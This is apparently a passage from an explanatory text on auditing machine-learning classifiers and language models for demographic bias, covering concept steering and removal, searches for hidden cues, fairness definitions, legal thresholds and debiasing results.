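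One control is to steer along random directions of the same length. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of biased scoring by language models that grade answers, found that random directions had effects at least ten times smaller than the bias direction. This rules out that any push of that size would have changed the scores as much, but a vector that mixes gender with something else would also pass this control. Another control is to copy all the activations from a matched application with the other name. If steering has a much larger effect than copying, the auditor should not attribute the excess to the name.

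Steering can also mislead an auditor who is looking for an unknown bias. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models trained to have biases about race, gender or age. An AI agent then tried to identify those biases, and its reports were scored from 1 to 5. In one example involving age, access to steering lowered the score from 3.11 to 1.00, after the agent had begun pursuing a false link between bipolar disorder and lithium. In an example involving race, a different tool, which lists words associated with the model's activations, raised the score from 3.44 to 4.44.

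### Removing the concept

An auditor can also remove the gender signal from the network's activations. If the classifier depends on gender, some decisions should change, and any gap that gender causes should shrink. Removing the signal usually changes the activations less than pushing applicants towards one extreme, so it is less likely to produce unnatural activations.

The most convincing use of this test is in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), which combined it with changes to the input. The study gave language models real CVs from the information technology sector, changing only the names and pronouns, and instructed the models not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction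 to accept only the top 10%, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points. The gaps always favoured black and female candidates.

The models' written explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 CVs depending on the candidate's demographic details, but it never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks then computed race and gender directions for the open models from a separate set of artificial examples. For each direction **u**, they found the midpoint *b* between the two groups' average positions and moved every input to it:

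**a**′ = **a** − (**a** · **u** − *b*)**u**

They applied this at every layer and to every word. The gaps usually fell below one percentage point and always stayed below 2.5.

Changing the names and then removing the directions gives better evidence of dependence than steering alone. The name changes show that the models respond to something about the candidate's apparent group, and the removal shows that this response passes through the race and gender directions. A second experiment makes it less likely that the directions merely recognise names. The researchers deleted the identifying details and added membership of an alumni network, either at a historically black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the black colleges, and removing the race direction, which came from other examples, greatly reduced the gap. The colleges may also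 differ in prestige, but removing a direction built from race labels would not obviously remove an effect of prestige.

Removal can damage the model, though. When Karvonen and Marks first tried setting each input's position along the direction to zero, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers. Using the midpoint between the two groups' averages changes the activations less. If one group averages 50 along the direction and the other 54, setting every input to zero moves the activations by more than 50, while setting every input to 52 moves them by about 2. Karvonen and Marks suspect that Gemma-3 was so sensitive because its activations are unusually large.

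Even the gentler method had side effects. The four open models scored 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test, with Gemma-3 12B dropping the most. In the realistic hiring task, the same model's overall acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient in general, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of the bias. With equal numbers in each group, raising one group to close a 12-point gap would increase the average by only 6 points. Closing a race gap and a gender gap of that size would add at most 12 points, less than the 13.5-point rise in the model's acceptance rate.

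An auditor who only counted changed decisions would mistake a general increase in leniency for dependence on race or gender. The gap between matched candidates is a better measure, because a general change in leniency affects both candidates. As a further check, the auditor could remove a few random directions in the same way, which should leave the gap in place.

Some methods, such as iterative nullspace projection, remove more than one direction. This method trains a linear classifier to recognise the concept, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats the process on what is left. Abraham and colleagues tested it on restaurant reviews. With five rating levels, it predicted the direction of an edit's effect as accurately as matching real reviews did in BERT and slightly better in RoBERTa, but no better than guessing in GPT-2. Removal may have an advantage over TCAV here because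 its effect depends on what a review already contains. Deleting the opinion about the food should lower the rating of a review that praises the food and raise the rating of one that complains about it.

Another approach is to train the network not to encode the concept. Klochkov and colleagues did this by penalising the length of the concept vector during training. They trained networks on handwritten digits with striped backgrounds, where the angle of the stripes indicated the digit, and tested them on digits without stripes. When they applied the penalty only to the last hidden layer, two networks reached about 98% accuracy and a third only 84%. Also applying the penalty to the third network's widest middle layer raised its accuracy to about 98%.

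They suspect that the third network had entangled its representations of stripes and digit shapes by the last layer, so that removing one damaged the other. The network may also have kept using stripes in a form that the penalty missed, which would lower the same test score. In either case, training produces a new network, whose behaviour can show whether a repair works. But an auditor has to intervene on the original classifier to find out whether it used gender.

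A classifier may still depend on gender even if removing the "male" direction leaves its predictions unchanged, because the network may also encode gender in other directions or along a curve that a linear method cannot delete. If swapping the woman for a man in the same coat still changes the label after the auditor has removed the direction, the classifier is using some difference between the two images that the direction does not capture.

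## Groups and cues the auditor did not name

Every test so far starts with a group the auditor has chosen. Suppose an auditor builds concept vectors for gender, race and age, and a program that screens job applications responds to none of them. The program may still reject people whose English reads as non-native.

The three vectors can miss this because each conceptual sensitivity is measured along a single vector. Suppose a layer has two activations, one that differs between men and women and one that rises with non-native phrasing. If the "interview" logit has the gradient (0, −5), its sensitivity is zero along the "male" vector (1, 0) but −5 along a vector for non-native phrasing, (0, 1). An auditor who tests only the "male" vector would miss the effect of phrasing. Comparing error rates has a similar limit, because it requires labels for each group.

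### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, again including Been Kim, tested how much this matters in practice in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and tell ten dog breeds apart. For some networks, they added a meaningless cue to the training images of one class. The cue was a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, which they count as non-visible. In the hand X-rays, that class was children who had not reached puberty.

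They then checked that each network had learned the cue. They added the cue to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. The spurious score is the share of these images that the network then assigned to the marked class. Networks that relied on a cue had to score above 0.85, and normal networks had to score below 0.1 for every cue and class. Because only the cue changes, a switch to the marked class is direct evidence that the network depends on the cue.

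For the hand X-rays, the ordinary TCAV concepts were six regions that radiologists examine, such as the wrist and the finger joints, with 325 images per concept. When the researchers also supplied the cue as a concept, TCAV detected reliance on tags and stripes but not on blur. When they used only the ordinary concepts, they found no significant difference in scores between normal networks and networks that relied on any of the cues. An auditor who tested every medically sensible concept could therefore have approved a network that assigns almost any tagged hand to the pre-puberty class.

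Adebayo and colleagues report only whether these tests were significant, and a weak test can miss a real difference. But the result is what we would expect from the arithmetic, since a "wrist" vector need not respond to a tag.

TCAV did better on false alarms. It did not suggest that the normal networks relied on the cues, although it did flag irrelevant colours and textures in other experiments, described earlier. Heat maps were less reliable. The researchers compared them with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a similarity index on which identical images score 1. For the hand X-rays, the four heat-map methods averaged 0.65 to 0.81 when the network relied on the tag and still averaged 0.46 to 0.61 when it did not, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence that the network used it.

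### What 200 people made of the explanations

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge the dog classifiers. Participants saw the predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: heat maps, TCAV scores, or the training images that most influenced a prediction. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group of participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

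| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Relies on cue, no warning | Relies on cue, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Participants rejected the faulty classifiers only when they had both TCAV scores and a warning, and only when the cue was visible. Without a warning, no explanation led them to clearly reject the classifiers.

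The warning may have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling normal classifiers from faulty ones. With TCAV scores, it lowered the median rating by one point for both, so the gap between them stayed at one point. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to confirm or rule this out.

### A demographic attribute left out

In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) describes a case where the overlooked cue was a patient's sex. Sharma trained simple disease classifiers on the activations of existing medical-image networks, removed the directions for age and sex, retrained the classifiers and measured how much accuracy they lost. A loss can mean that the classifier used age or sex as a shortcut, or that the disease changes the image in the same way as ageing does, so that removing the age direction also removes part of the disease signal.

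To separate these explanations, Sharma paired each patient who had the disease with a healthy patient of similar age, so that age no longer predicted the diagnosis. For glaucoma, one of the three retinal networks still showed a loss in nearly every set of pairs, which looked like a real overlap between disease and ageing. The loss disappeared when the pairs also matched on sex. The same happened for enlarged hearts in three chest X-ray networks. An auditor who considered only age would have mistaken a dependence on sex for a biological overlap between disease and ageing. The effects were small, at most 0.008 in AUC, and the smallest effect the test can detect is about 0.005.

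### Searching the classifier's mistakes

One way to address the objection is to let a program propose the concepts. Adebayo and colleagues examined an early method, ACE, which cuts images into segments and runs TCAV on groups of similar segments. The cutting step isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples they tried, and it did not work for stripes or blur.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* proposes a different search, which needs images with correct class labels but no group labels. For each class, the method cuts the images that the classifier assigned to that class into patches. It then finds a small number of concept vectors, ten in the photograph experiments, whose weighted sums approximate the patches' activations. The weights can't be negative, so a concept is either active in an image or absent.

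The method then turns to the classifier's mistakes. Training would use the gradient of the error to adjust the network's weights, but here the network stays fixed and the image's activations move one step in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the classifier has missed a waterbird. The picture still shows a waterbird, so whatever the step adds is probably a missing side cue, such as water in the background. If the classifier has mistaken a landbird for a waterbird, whatever the step takes away is probably a misleading side cue. Each concept's score is

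½ × (rise in the share of missed images where it is active + fall in the share of wrongly included images where it is active)

If the share of images in which "sea" is active rises from 10% to 80% among the missed waterbirds and falls from 90% to 30% among the mislabelled landbirds, the concept's score is ½ × (0.7 + 0.6) = 0.65. The researchers flag concepts that score above 0.55.

The researchers tested the method on Waterbirds, which contains images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and on CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits. The CelebA network classified hair as blond or non-blond after training on pictures in which hair colour and gender were strongly correlated. To check whether the flagged concepts mattered, the researchers removed them from the activations and measured accuracy on the combination of bird type and background, or of hair colour and gender, that the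 network classified least accurately.

| Concepts removed | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Same number, chosen at random | 43.7% | 45.4% |
| Flagged concepts | 63.8% | 53.8% |

On Waterbirds, the most common flagged concepts showed vegetation and open water, and removing them helped far more than removing random concepts. The gain on CelebA is less certain, because the results of removing random concepts varied widely (±17.9 points).

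The search did not find gender in CelebA. The flagged concepts had an average correlation of only 0.16 with the gender labels, compared with 0.12 for the others, and none exceeded 0.4. The flagged concepts showed hair, lips and facial hair, eyes with make-up, foreheads and dark backgrounds. The researchers think this is because signs of gender are scattered over the whole face, so no single patch contains them all. Gender would probably be at least as hard to find in hospital photographs, where the signs extend well beyond the face.

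Knowing the groups in advance still helps a great deal. Methods that use gender labels and retrain the network reach 81% to 89% accuracy on the worst-performing CelebA group, although some of that advantage comes from the retraining.

The search also depends on mistakes that reveal the cue. If nearly all the doctors in the auditor's photographs are men, a classifier that relies on gender will make few errors on them. For classifiers built on a vision-language model, *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) avoids this problem by comparing the classifier's weights for each class directly with phrases such as "forest", so it can name a cue without any misclassified examples. *ConceptScope* (2025) searches the training images instead, and recovered known biases in collections that include CelebA. But a skew in the training images doesn't establish that the classifier learned it, so the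 auditor would still have to test the classifier.

### An agent that proposes and tests hypotheses

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as an agent to carry out the search. The agent receives an image classifier and a target, such as "tie". It can look at the real images that score highest, generate new ones and edit existing ones, for example by changing the colour of a suit. It proposes explanations for the scores, runs experiments and settles on a description of the bias.

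The agent must then check its description. A separate copy of the language model writes prompts for pictures that should score high and pictures that should score low if the description is right. An image generator produces the pictures, and the classifier scores them. If the two sets of scores are not far enough apart, the agent examines the failures and starts again, for up to ten rounds. Most runs end after two to four rounds.

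To test the agent, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers with known biases. Each combined an object detector with a second program that lowered the score when a chosen attribute was missing. Nearly half of the biases concerned the gender or age of a person in the picture, such as an apron detector that scored aprons higher when women wore them. For the stronger biases, a language model acting as judge chose the agent's description over those of three simpler methods about 60% of the time, a clear but modest advantage over the 50% that would mean no preference.

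The agent could therefore detect demographic cues, but its descriptions were less accurate when the bias reversed a stereotype, as with an apron detector that favoured men. The researchers suspect that the language model's own biases limited its hypotheses. The image generator was also biased, and almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. The agent also tended to stop too early. When a classifier responded to either of two attributes, the agent found both in only one of five cases, but it found both in four of five when the classifier required them together. An agent that discovered a preference for offices might therefore stop before testing for gender.

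These tests partly named demographic bias, because the agent's instructions listed race, gender and age as things to consider. The discoveries reported for two widely used models were about settings and poses. CLIP gave higher scores to teachers in classrooms and scientists in laboratories, and the object detector YOLOv8 relied on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. On real photographs, YOLOv8's average score was 0.49 for pedestrians at crosswalks and 0.07 for others. These findings do not rule out demographic biases in either model. The agent's language model is about two years old, and a current one might propose better hypotheses.

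### Unexpected cues in written applications

The best evidence that an automatic search can find demographic cues comes from language models that make decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 30 applications for each of three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions) and suggest cues that might influence the decision. For each cue, a program rewrote the applications in two versions, one strengthening the cue and one removing it, and compared the decisions, correcting for the number of cues tested. It reported only cues that the deciding model rarely cited in its written reasoning.

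Across seven models, the search found preferences for women and for applicants from ethnic minorities, which earlier researchers had also found by hand. It also found cues that an auditor might not have listed. QwQ-32B invited applicants with Spanish language skills to interview 4.0 percentage points more often, although the job did not require Spanish. Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.8 points more often for applicants who seemed proficient in English, and 4.4 points more often for applications in a formal tone.

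When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to be biased, their search caught 34 of 40 planted biases. The search can only test cues that the proposing model generates, and these vary between runs. In five runs on the same loan task, it found a gender bias every time but an English proficiency bias only four times. Because the search can miss cues this way, they let people add their own candidates.

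### Recognising a group in what the search finds

Someone still has to recognise a discovered cue as a demographic group or a proxy for one. In the CelebA experiment, an automatic labeller described one flagged concept with words such as "eyebrow", "eyelash" and "make up". A person can connect these words with gender. The auditor could instead measure the concept's correlation with gender labels, but only after deciding that gender was worth checking.

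Automatic labels can also be wrong or incomplete. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) studied the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models. One feature had the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to heart-valve replacements. Another responded to explicit mentions of black patients, and also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. The label "Black" would be partly accurate for this feature, but an auditor who relied on it would miss the stigmatising associations.

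An automatic search for features can miss a direction that an auditor can find by naming the groups. Tripathy and Buckmann looked for autoencoder features that differed between mortgage applications with typically black and typically white names. None of the features they found had a recognisable racial meaning. Yet the vector they made by contrasting the two named groups could reverse the model's decisions, though with very large steps. They suggest that the model spreads racial information over many features, or that their autoencoders were too small to isolate it.

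*Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that the neurons associated with explicit ethnic labels such as "Asian" only partly overlapped with those associated with indirect signs of ethnicity, such as languages and countries. An auditor who identifies only the neurons for explicit labels could therefore miss a model's response to "Vietnam".

Once someone suspects that a cue is a proxy for a group, the auditor can build a concept set for the cue and repeat the test on new examples. The search produces many candidates, and some will look important by chance. The auditor also needs data on the people affected. For example, formal English is a proxy for national origin at a bank only if the bank's applicants from different countries differ in how formally they write.

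## When dependence on a protected attribute is a problem

Even if an audit shows that a classifier responds to a demographic group, or to a proxy for one, the classifier is biased only if that dependence is unjustified. Whether it is justified depends on what the classifier is for and on what fairness requires.

### Fair process and fair outcome

Fairness of outcome concerns the decisions that groups receive, such as their approval or error rates, while fairness of process concerns how the classifier reaches those decisions. Most fairness measures cover only outcomes, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*.

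Researchers disagree about what makes a process fair. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed measuring fairness by the share of people who consider every input feature fair to use. People generally accepted using a defendant's own criminal history to predict reoffending but objected to using the family's criminal history. Wang and colleagues reply that a list of inputs doesn't show how a model uses them. They call a process fair if the model applies the same reasoning to similar people in different groups, which they test by comparing how much each feature contributed to those people's predictions.

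Outcomes can be equal even when the process is not. Popoola and Sheppard describe two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group and both get the loan, although the model penalises one more for debt and rewards the other more for income. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone who scores above zero. It gives a man 3 points for his income and subtracts 1 for his debt, but gives a woman with the same finances 2 points and subtracts 1.5. They score 2 and 0.5, so both get the loan. If both had twice as much debt, he would score 1 and she would score −1, so only he would get the loan. An unfair process can therefore be a sign of unequal outcomes that the test cases missed.

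A classifier can also approve groups at different rates without using the protected attribute. A program that approves applicants based only on whether they earn over $40,000 applies the same rule to everyone. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women earn that much, the women's approval rate will be two-thirds of the men's.

### No dependence, justified dependence or outcomes alone

On the strictest view, a decision should never depend on a protected attribute, because people don't choose their sex or ancestry and a group's average may not describe a particular member. The requirement is also simple to state: changing the attribute should not change the decision.

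However, a classifier can meet this requirement and still use proxies for the protected attribute. For example, a lender's program that never receives an applicant's gender can give lower scores to graduates of women's colleges. *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (2022) warns that checking a model only for features explicitly tied to protected attributes has much the same weakness as "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a model is fair if it ignores those attributes. The strict view also rules out medical classifiers that use a patient's sex, even when doing so helps patients.

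A second view allows dependence when there is a good reason for it. Popoola and Sheppard describe formal versions that start from a diagram of causes and effects and permit only some routes from the attribute to the decision. In an English speaking test, someone's first language may affect their grammar, which should affect the score. It may also affect their accent, which arguably should not affect the score if they are easy to understand.

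The diagram makes a disagreement explicit but doesn't settle it, because someone still has to decide which routes are acceptable. An acceptable route can also transmit the effects of earlier discrimination. If a university once rejected qualified women, an employer who requires its degree will pass that disadvantage on.

The third view is that only outcomes matter. A model affects people through its decisions, and an auditor can compare those without access to the network. In the mortgage test by Tripathy and Buckmann, Gemma-3 approved 27.27% of applications with white names and 27.13% of the same applications with black names. On this view, the model passes regardless of how it responds to extreme steering.

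Even so, the name changed the decision for 22 of the 1,500 pairs. The model approved 12 only under the white name and 10 only under the black name. The approval rates nearly match because these changes almost cancel out, but an applicant can still lose a mortgage because of a name. The changes may have nothing to do with race, since any new name might change the decision in a borderline case. Swapping one white name for another would show how often that happens.

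Judging by outcomes also requires choosing between measures that can conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay a loan. A perfect predictor makes no errors but approves more men than women. To approve 50 of each, the lender would have to refuse at least 10 men who would repay and approve at least 10 women who would not. Popoola and Sheppard cite proofs that equal approval rates, equal error rates and scores that mean the same thing in every group conflict in general.

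Allowing justified dependence is the most workable default for an audit, as long as the organisation using the classifier has to provide the justification. Outcomes still need a separate check, because an apparently fair process could make a harmful result easier to accept. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to support an unfair outcome when they felt the process was fair.

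### Ability, sex and relevant proxies

Dutch speakers averaged 0.82 points more than others on the English test that Labroo and colleagues studied, so a grader that responds to a "Dutch" vector may just be scoring English ability. An auditor could check by comparing Dutch speakers with others who received the same score from human examiners. If the examiners gave both groups a 4.0 but the grader averaged 4.2 for the Dutch speakers and 3.9 for the rest, the grader might be giving people higher scores because they speak Dutch.

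Even this comparison can mislead, because examiners make mistakes. Dutch speakers usually score higher, so a Dutch speaker with a 4.0 is more likely than others with a 4.0 to have deserved a better score. A perfectly fair grader could therefore give those Dutch speakers slightly higher scores. Having several examiners score each recording would reduce the problem.

Suppose the grader raises a speaker's score for being Dutch, and that this makes it more accurate on average because six short answers leave a speaker's ability uncertain. The bonus would still be unjustified in a test that certifies each person's own English. A Dutch speaker with weak English would get credit for other Dutch speakers' ability, and a strong speaker from a lower-scoring group could be put at a disadvantage.

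In medicine, sex can be evidence about the patient's condition. When testing language models for gender bias, Cyberey and colleagues therefore discarded exam questions in which sex could affect the clinical outcome. Answering those questions correctly may require a model to consider sex. A model that ignored it when assessing lower abdominal pain, for example, could miss an ectopic pregnancy.

A classifier can give sex too much weight even when there is a medical reason to use it. If a disease is twice as common in men, the classifier may reasonably start with a higher estimate for a man, but it should still respond to a clear test result in a woman. The auditor can compare the size of sex's effect on the estimate with the medical evidence and check the error rates for both sexes.

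Some proxies are also relevant to the task. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) give examples in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*. Their models recognise activities in photographs by first scoring each picture for named concepts. To find concepts linked to gender, the researchers trained a model of this kind to predict gender instead. The concepts with the most weight included "a necktie" and "a football" for men, and "a blouse" and "a nurse" for women. A football also helps to identify a game, while a necktie is little help in recognising most activities.

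Using a cue can be justified for one job but not another. Fluent English is essential for a telephone interpreter and matters much less in many warehouse jobs, although it may correlate just as strongly with national origin in both. An auditor can check whether the cue predicts good work within each group, and whether a more specific measure would predict good work equally well. For example, a short test of whether applicants understand safety instructions could replace a general preference for formal English.

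### Whether a relevant feature counts equally

A feature that may legitimately affect a decision should normally count in the same way for everyone. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) tested whether a classifier of toxic comments used sentiment (how positive or negative a text is) in the same way for every identity group. They compared this to the Harvard admissions case, in which critics argued that the university gave less weight to the achievements of Asian American applicants than to those of white applicants.

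The classifier estimates whether a comment is toxic and whether it belongs to narrower categories, such as insults, threats and attacks on an identity group. Negative sentiment is a clue to toxicity but not proof of it; for example, "Muslims are grieving" is negative without being abusive.

The researchers chose 500 adjectives from a lexicon with human sentiment ratings, 100 for each of five levels from very negative to very positive. They put each adjective into the template "They are [adjective]", then replaced "They" with one of seven identity groups, or with "These people" or "These things" for comparison.

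For each concept, the researchers computed 100 vectors, each by averaging the activations for 50 randomly chosen example sentences. They calculated a TCAV score for each vector on 1,000 random tweets and averaged the 100 scores.

The researchers checked the method with two control concepts. A concept made from random tweets scored 0 for every category, as they expected. A concept made by putting swear words into the template scored 0.88 for toxicity and 0.89 for insults. The table gives the toxicity scores for sentiment.

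| Subject of the sentence | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| These things | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
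| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only negative adjectives counted towards toxicity in sentences about "They" or "These people", but even very positive adjectives did in sentences about black people or gay people. Negative statements about disabled people had little or no effect. The classifier might therefore flag praise of one group and miss abuse of another.

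Neutral statements about women scored 0.98 for identity attack, while the same statements about "these people" scored 0. Statements about gay people scored between 0.73 and 0.88 for sexually explicit content at every level of sentiment, and no other group scored above 0 in that category.

The size of these differences is less certain. Each vector is a plain average, with no comparison set subtracted, so it also contains whatever short English sentences have in common. This probably explains why the random tweets scored 0 instead of about 0.5. A score of 0 means moving along the vector didn't raise the logit for any tweet. It may have lowered the logit, so the score doesn't show that the classifier ignored the concept. If the shared part of the vector pushes the logit down, a fairly small difference between two groups could raise the score from 0 to nearly 1.

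Nejadgholi and colleagues also measured directly how much the sentences beginning with "They" change the classifier's output. Adding a very negative sentence to a tweet raised the average probability of "toxic" by 0.22, and adding a negative one raised it by 0.12. The positive sentences had no effect. Repeating this test with the group names would show how much the differences between groups matter in practice.

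They conclude that "Black people are wonderful" would make the labels for toxicity, identity attack and insult more likely, but their scores don't support this for insult. Very positive statements about black people scored 0.92 for toxicity, 0.99 for identity attack and 0 for insult.

The classifier's developer had already tried to reduce outcome disparities by training it to predict both toxicity and identity, and by optimising a measure that included accuracy on comments mentioning particular groups. Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that optimising for fair outcomes does not guarantee a fair process. Their results support this, but they are not an example of an unfair process with equal outcomes, because if praise of gay people gets a higher toxicity score than praise of women, the outcomes differ too.

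### How people use evidence of bias

Evidence of dependence is useful only if people recognise it and act on it. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether people do in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. (This is a different Goyal from the one who led the work on causal concept effects.) The researchers asked 350 people in the United States to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model deliberately biased against women.

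Some participants saw each applicant's gender, and others saw the applicant's university, which was a proxy for gender because some applicants had attended women's colleges. In each of two rounds, participants judged five men and five women. The model predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay. Some participants also received an explanation, a bar chart showing how much each feature had contributed to the prediction.

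People were more likely to recognise the model as unfair when the chart showed gender, but a chart that showed university made no significant difference to how fair they thought the model was. In both cases, people with explanations made less equal decisions, because they accepted fewer women. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the model's predictions.

Between the rounds, the researchers told participants that the model was biased. They also told some of those in the university condition which colleges were linked to women. Among participants who already had explanations of the university feature, either form of disclosure made decisions more equal in the second round. But decisions with both explanations and disclosure were not significantly fairer than decisions with neither, so the disclosures mainly undid the harm from the explanations. One participant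 wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

The participants were not loan officers, and they saw charts of input features instead of concept scores. Still, the results give reason to doubt that human reviewers will correct a biased classifier just because they see an explanation. They also suggest that an audit report should name the group a proxy stands for, because readers may not recognize it themselves.

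Researchers have often assumed that explanations promote fairness. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and found seven common claims about these benefits. Some claims were that explanations help people report unfairness, find its sources and reduce it. Another was that explanations make people see a system as fairer, which is not clearly a benefit, since a misleading explanation could make an unfair system seem fairer too.

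Deck and colleagues found that claims about how explanation methods support fairness are often vague or poorly matched to what the methods can do. A fully transparent model can still be unfair, and an auditor can compare error rates without any explanation. A model's owner may also be able to manipulate explanations to hide the model's dependence on a protected attribute. Deck and colleagues ask anyone who makes such a claim to specify the method, the kind of fairness, how the method supports it and who benefits.

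### Thresholds and the law

Almost any classifier will show some response to a demographic group, so an audit needs a limit. In their steering audit, Cyberey and colleagues set a maximum, ε, for the average sensitivity to an attribute that should not matter. For a feature that should matter, such as grades in university admissions, they propose that the absolute value of the average sensitivity be at least ε.

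The average effect can hide effects on individuals. If steering towards "female" raises the predicted risk by 5 percentage points for half the applicants and lowers it by 5 for the other half, the average effect is zero and the model passes any limit on it. An auditor should therefore set a second limit on how many individual decisions may change.

The best-known threshold for outcomes is the four-fifths rule, which compares the acceptance rates of two groups. Under US anti-discrimination law, as Goyal and colleagues describe it, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. Their model accepted 40% of women and 60% of men, a ratio of 0.67. But each participant saw only five women and five men per round, so this ratio is weak evidence. Accepting one more woman would have raised it to 1.

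The rule's result also depends on whether the auditor compares hiring rates or rejection rates. If an employer hires 2% of male applicants and 1% of female applicants, the ratio of hiring rates is 0.5, but the rejection rates are almost equal, at 98% and 99%. An auditor should report the rates as well as the ratio.

The limit ε should reflect the number of people affected and how serious an error is for them. If a bank has 50,000 female applicants a year, a gap of one percentage point means 500 more refusals. The same gap in a program that sorts holiday photographs would do far less harm.

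Cyberey and colleagues define requirements before running the test, based on the system's intended function, regulations and the interests of the people involved. Defining them first prevents a company from choosing a limit because its classifier already meets it. The company shouldn't set the limit alone, because it benefits from a loose one. For a diagnostic program, doctors can judge whether sex is relevant, but patients and regulators should have a say in how much unequal error is acceptable.

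According to Goyal and colleagues, US law also bars lenders from considering protected features such as gender when they allocate loans. An auditor can check the four-fifths rule using acceptance rates calculated from decisions alone, so a TCAV score adds nothing to that check. TCAV measures internal sensitivity, so the score is more relevant to whether a lending program considered gender. It would still be weak evidence by itself, because the concept vector may represent something besides gender.

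In the European Union, the main legislation is the AI Act. Tripathy and Buckmann cite it among the frameworks that emphasise measures to detect, prevent and mitigate bias, and argue that checking outputs alone is not enough. Wang and colleagues note that the Act generally does not distinguish fair processes from fair outcomes. Internal tests could help a company look for bias, but a high sensitivity score does not prove unlawful discrimination. Rules vary by sector and change over time, so an auditor should check the current legal text before calling a result unlawful.

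### Reporting and repairing a biased classifier

An audit report should state the finding in terms of people and decisions. For the doctor–nurse classifier, it might say that replacing the man with a woman in 500 matched photographs changed the label from "doctor" to "nurse" in 9% of cases, exceeding the 1% limit the hospital had set before the test. It should also explain why the dependence is unjustified.

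The internal results can then support this finding. The report should describe the concept and comparison sets and include the layer-by-layer results. It should give error rates by group and list the groups and settings the auditor did not test. If the classifier uses a proxy, the report should name the group the proxy stands for and give evidence of the link.

The right fix depends on the cause. If a relevant feature counts differently for different groups, the developer can collect training examples that correct the imbalance. For the toxicity classifier, Nejadgholi and colleagues recommend adding positive comments about gay people, black people and Muslims, and very negative comments about disabled people. If a medical program gives sex too much weight, removing sex could make its diagnoses worse, so the developer should adjust its effect to match the medical evidence.

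Deleting a proxy does not reliably reduce bias. Tong and colleagues removed the most gender-linked concepts from their activity classifier and retrained it. The bias did not fall, apparently because the new model used the same information from the remaining concepts. Switching off about 50 concepts without retraining reduced the bias by at most 0.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points.

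Adversarial debiasing worked better. In this method, a second model predicts the person's gender from the classifier's output, and the classifier is trained to recognise activities while making that prediction less accurate. The researchers applied adversarial debiasing to an ordinary classifier and to two versions of the concept-based one. To measure bias amplification, they added random errors to the true activity labels until the labels matched the classifier's performance, then calculated how much more accurately gender could be predicted from the classifier's predicted activities than from those labels.

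| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias amplification before | Bias amplification after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.10% | 42.83% | 8.68% | 7.21% |
| Concept-based, with few links from concepts to activities | 41.51% | 40.06% | 8.19% | 6.87% |
| Concept-based, with only each picture's strongest concepts | 43.35% | 42.69% | 7.84% | 6.29% |

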